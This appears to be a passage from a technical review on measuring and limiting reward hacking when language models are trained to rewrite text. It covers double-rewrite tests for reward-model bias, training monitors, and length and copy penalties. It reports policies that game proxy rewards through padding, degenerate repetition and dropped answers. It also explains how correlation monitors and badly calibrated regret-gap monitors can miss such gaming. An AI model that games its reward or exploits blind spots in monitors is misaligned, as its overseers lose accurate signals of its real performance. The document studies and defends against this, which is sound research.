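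Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, estimate this by having a language model rewrite each text. They give GPT-4o a text and an instruction to change one attribute, such as sentiment, and nothing else. GPT-4o doesn't fully obey. It nearly always corrects typos, for example, so a comparison between an original and its rewrite also measures the value of correct spelling. Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original attribute, and leave the original out of the comparison. For a text that has the attribute, the two estimates are:

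one rewrite: R(original) − R(rewrite)

two rewrites: R(rewrite of rewrite) − R(rewrite)

For a text that lacks the attribute, the signs are reversed. When two rewrites are compared, GPT-4o has produced both texts, so its typo corrections cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested this on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. The table shows two examples from a version with typos in 30% of the words.

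| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Effect of vowel, one rewrite | Effect of vowel, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The estimate from one rewrite counts the two points lost to typos as an effect of the vowel. Across the whole set, this estimate and the simple comparison of averages both moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos. The estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

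On leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. This weakens the evidence from correlations, but Singhal and colleagues also trained policies on their reward models, and the outputs became longer. The double rewrite measures the average effect on ordinary texts, whereas a policy can learn to produce texts much longer than any in the test set. Reber and colleagues say they don't know how a reward model's sensitivity affects a policy trained on it.

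Their proof that the method works assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and that they affect the score independently of the attribute. Both assumptions are doubtful for length, because a request to lengthen a text invites new content and a request to shorten it invites omissions. The instruction therefore has to specify how to change the length. A developer could run the test once with "restate the same points" and once with "add relevant detail". If a reward model raises the score equally for both, it rewards padding.

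The score from a reward model for rewriting may also depend on how many words differ from the source. A text that GPT-4o has rewritten twice probably differs more from the source than one it has rewritten once. If the second rewrite adds b points to the score, the estimate is b too high for texts that started long and b too low for texts that started short. These errors cancel in the overall average if the test set contains equal numbers of each. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice for this test costs about $60.

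### Two monitors for a training run

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, propose two ways to monitor a policy during training. Both compare the proxy score p with a trusted score q, which the policy is not trained on. The first is the correlation between the two scores over the most recent outputs. The other is the regret gap, which uses smoothed averages P and Q:

regret gap at time t = [P(t) − P(0)] − α · [Q(t) − Q(0)]

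α = Cov(P, Q) / Var(Q), calculated over a warm-up period

The constant α converts trusted points into proxy points at the rate that held during the warm-up. The gap is therefore the part of the proxy's rise that the trusted score does not account for.

In the invented log below, the proxy is a reward model's average score and the trusted score is readers' average rating out of 10. The correlation uses the latest four readings, and the warm-up is the first four, which give α = 2.

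| Reading | Proxy | Readers' rating | Correlation | Regret gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.5 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5.5 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 6.0 | 0.77 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 5.5 | −0.77 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 5.0 | −0.94 | 6 |

At reading 8, for example, the gap is (7 − 1) − 2 × (5 − 5) = 6. The gap starts to grow as soon as the rating stops rising, while the correlation stays high for two more readings because its window still includes earlier progress.

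The correlation can fail to detect gaming because it does not depend on the average level of the scores. Suppose the policy starts adding the same padding to every output, which raises every proxy score by 2 and lowers every rating by 1. Once the window contains only padded outputs, the correlation is the same as before.

The regret gap is reliable only if the proxy is not being gamed during the warm-up. If the run had started at reading 5, with readings 5 to 8 as the warm-up, α would be about −2.5. The gap at reading 8 would then be only (7 − 4) − (−2.5) × (5 − 6) = 0.5, although the proxy had risen by 3 points and the rating had fallen by 1, because α would reflect gaming as the normal relationship between the scores. A rating that barely changes during the warm-up is also a problem, because calculating α then means dividing by a number close to zero.

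### What the monitors showed on legal questions

Sahoo and Shenk trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy score that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The trusted score was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. During training, the average proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 test questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%, because the share of outputs with a readable answer fell from 90% to 11%. The regret gap reached values near 2 during training and ended at 1.10, when the correlation was −0.02.

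Both figures correctly indicate that the proxy rose without a matching improvement, but the trusted score fell only slightly despite the collapse. Before training, 50% of answers were right and 40% wrong, giving an average score of 0.10. After training, about 7% were right and 4% wrong, giving an average of roughly 0.035. If missing answers had counted as wrong, the average would have dropped from 0 to −0.86. The correlation was also close to zero for most of the run, so its final value does not indicate a change. If α was also near zero, the regret gap measured little more than the proxy's rise.

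The warm-up covered the first tenth of training, about 48 of 476 steps. Accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, so Sahoo and Shenk probably calibrated the regret gap on a policy that was already getting worse.

The 256-token limit may have cut off the policy's answers, in which case the policy may not have learned to avoid answering. Its outputs grew until they filled the limit, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility, and they also report only one training run. The experiment clearly shows the score rising without better answers, but it is only weak evidence that the monitors would give a useful warning elsewhere.

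A third monitor, meant to measure how much an output looks like legal writing, failed outright. It depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also favoured. After training, nearly every output scored close to the maximum, whether or not it contained a correct answer. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a monitor must not share features with the reward.

Rewriting has no answer key, unlike legal questions. When a threshold rule supplies the labels, its verdicts can serve as a trusted score for monitoring the reward model without human ratings. Monitoring the rule itself still requires readers to rate a sample of outputs.

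### Measures linked to the reward and independent ones

*Reviser* (Diab, 2026) applies the same principle to evaluation by stating which measures overlap with the reward. The paper describes small language models that write by moving a cursor and inserting and deleting words. During reinforcement learning, the reward is higher for text that is predictable to another language model, Qwen2.5. It is lower for repetition, outputs under 150 tokens and models that stop using the cursor.

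The table gives results for the 100-million-parameter model before and after this stage. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and lower is better. MAUVE compares the statistics of generated and human text. The judges' figures are the share of comparisons that Reviser wins against an ordinary model of the same size.

| Measure | Overlap with reward | Before | After |
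|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, GPT-2 | yes | 22.2 | 18.4 |
| Perplexity, Dream-7B (built on Qwen2.5) | yes | 18.9 | 15.6 |
| MAUVE | partly | 0.927 | 0.931 |
| Skywork judge | no | 53.0% | 53.3% |
| Codex judge | no | 21.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude judge | no | 19.2% | 26.8% |

Both perplexities improved by about 17%, as expected from a reward for predictable text. Skywork's result did not change, but Codex and Claude chose the trained model's output more often than before. Both increases exceeded their margins of error, so at least part of the gain seems to be real.

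For these comparisons, Diab cut both texts to the length of the shorter one and showed them to the judge in both orders, counting a split verdict as a tie. An earlier version of the model won 62.5% of Skywork's comparisons on full texts but 53.9% at matched length. Its texts were shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 220, so the full-text comparison apparently favoured brevity. Judges more often favour long texts, so it isn't safe to assume the direction of the bias. Part of the difference may also be due to order, because the full-text test used only one.

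Cutting works less well for rewriting, because it removes padding at the end of a text that the comparison should detect, and it can make a complete rewrite seem to omit content. Comparing outputs that already have similar lengths avoids both problems. One way to pair them is to use Singhal and colleagues' bands of 20 tokens.

Lyu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite texts so that machines translate them better. The reward was the improvement in xCOMET, a learned measure of translation quality. As a more independent check, they used GEMBA, which prompts a language model to find translation errors (lower scores are better). GEMBA scores improved for all six translation models tested, for example from 8.73 to 7.36 for Gemma 3.

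They then tried an extra step that kept whichever text, original or rewritten, led to the translation with the higher score on the training metric. This raised xCOMET for Gemma 3 from 50.0 to 50.7 but left GEMBA almost unchanged at 7.34. For Qwen3, xCOMET rose from 42.2 to 43.0 while GEMBA got slightly worse. Without GEMBA as an independent measure, the extra step would have looked like a further gain in quality.

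### Copy and length penalties in Catalan simplification

Developers can also try to prevent gaming by adding penalties to the reward. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, needed them because their model often failed to stop and kept writing until it reached the maximum length. The surplus text frequently raised its SARI score. It could lower the score for deletions, but it also gave the output more chances to match words that the reference had added or kept. They therefore used this reward:

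reward = max(0, SARI/100 − copy penalty) × length factor

The copy penalty is 0.5 if the output is identical to the source and the reference is not. An unchanged copy can earn at most about a third of the full SARI score, so the penalty reduces its reward to zero. But a model can avoid the penalty by changing a single word.

The length factor is 1 if the output is at most five words longer than the reference. For longer outputs, it is exp(−4 × extra words / reference length), where extra words are all those beyond the reference length. With a 20-word reference, an output of 25 words keeps its whole reward, one of 26 words keeps 30% and one of 40 words keeps 2%. The drop at the sixth extra word strongly discourages outputs over the limit, but the factor does little to encourage outputs shorter than the limit.

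During training, the share of outputs that triggered the length penalty fell from almost 50% to between 0% and 5%. The model trained on English data also raised its SARI score from 43.3 to 44.5 on the more reliable of the two Catalan tests. Versions trained on Catalan and Spanish translations of the same data did not improve significantly on that test. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues did not train a model without the penalties for comparison, or ask people to rate the results. But the length penalty very probably worked, since outputs with the surplus text tended to score higher on SARI alone. The effect of the copy penalty is unknown because they do not report how often the model copied its source.

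### Length and similarity terms for hard-to-translate text

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, had the opposite aim to Lyu and colleagues. They trained a model to make English sentences harder to translate, so that the results could serve as test material. Their reward is a weighted sum:

- The difficulty term is five times the drop in predicted translation quality, limited to between −2 and 2.
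- The length term has a weight of 0.4. It is highest when the length ratio is about 1, and it is −2 when the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2.
- The similarity term has a weight of 0.8. It is 0.5 if a text encoder gives the source and the rewrite a similarity of at least 0.70, and −0.5 otherwise.
- Two grammar terms have weights of 0.5 and 0.2.

In earlier versions, the similarity term kept rising as the rewrite got closer to the source, so the model made minimal edits, and training collapsed sooner. The fixed cut-off removed the incentive to copy, because a rewrite with a similarity of 0.75 earns as much as one with 0.99.

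The model still collapsed later. At step 2,000, it rewrote a sentence about Guinness losing its cool as "This'll be the year Guinness gets its mojo whacked." By step 3,000, its whole output for that sentence was "high-five", repeated seven times. This output passes the length test, with 7 words against 13 in the source. By the published scores, it gets about 1.5 points for difficulty, compared with 0.4 for the version at step 2,000. That gain of 1.1 points is larger than the 0.8 lost by failing the similarity test, and the grammar terms evidently did not make up the difference. If the scores had been multiplied, as *Keep it Simple* does, a failed test could have reduced the whole reward to zero.

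Zogaj and colleagues dealt with the collapse by using the model from step 2,000, which they chose by tracking grammar, naturalness, repeated word pairs and translation difficulty. Ten people then rated the English texts and their German translations from 1 to 100. Translation quality fell from 56.5 for the original texts to 41.3 for the rewrites, although training had used only Italian. Naturalness fell from 67.1 to 60.0, whereas the automatic judge's naturalness score had risen from 82.0 to 87.2. The judge was the same language model that the rewriter had started from, so its scores may have been biased towards the kind of text the rewriter produced.

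### Which penalties researchers tested

Lyu and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 to discourage nonsense that exploits the metric. Their rewriter showed no obvious gaming. It copied its source in only 6% to 8% of cases, while versions trained on example rewrites did so in 76% to 90%, and the median length was unchanged. But the low rate of copying may be due to the form of the reward, which is based on improvement and so is zero for an unchanged text. Training also lasted at most one pass through the data, which by itself limits over-optimisation.

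The clearest test of a penalty is to train the same model again without it. None of the penalties in the table has had a full test of this kind.

| Penalty | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Length factor, Catalan simplification | Far fewer overlong outputs after training |
| Copy penalty, Catalan simplification | Assumed |
| Length term, hard-to-translate text | Assumed; the model collapsed despite it |
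| Similarity cut-off, hard-to-translate text | Better than an earlier version, but no figures |
| KL penalty, rewriting for translation | Assumed |

Earlier work on *RLDE*'s penalties and CALIF's bounds showed that removal tests are feasible. They require an extra training run for each penalty, which takes a modest amount of compute for models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

### A check list for reward models trained on threshold labels

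The tests above suggest four checks. A developer can run all but the last before training a policy.

1. Collect about 400 pairs of rewrites in which both have the same source and nearly the same length, and have readers choose the better one. Count how often the reward model agrees with them, then repeat the count for pairs of unequal length. Chance alone moves each result by about 2.5 percentage points. If agreement is high for unequal pairs but close to 50% for matched ones, the score mostly reflects length.

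2. Paste each source one to five times and score the results as answers to a request to paraphrase, alongside a good rewrite. Under RewriteLM's printed rule, one or two copies fail, but three or more can pass. A jump in score at three copies suggests that the reward model has learned the rule's mistake. If the score keeps climbing from three to five, the reward model has added a mistake of its own, since the rule gives all of these the same label. Scoring the same texts with the reward model from before fine-tuning shows whether the threshold labels caused the preference.

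3. Apply both the rule and the reward model to human reference rewrites and to the SFT model's outputs for the same requests. Good human rewrites that fail the rule reveal errors in the labels. If a human rewrite passes but scores below an output that readers like less, the reward model is ranking passing texts badly.

4. After training the policy, report results separately for each type of request, next to those for an unchanged copy of the source. Include the median and the 95th percentile of the length ratio, the pass rate, a measure that shares no features with the reward, and readers' ratings of at least 50 outputs per type. In Diab's editing tests, the cursor model's overall lead in SARI came from requests to neutralise biased wording. On those requests, the smaller cursor model scored 66.5 and a conventional rewriter 49.0, but an unchanged copy scored 69.1.
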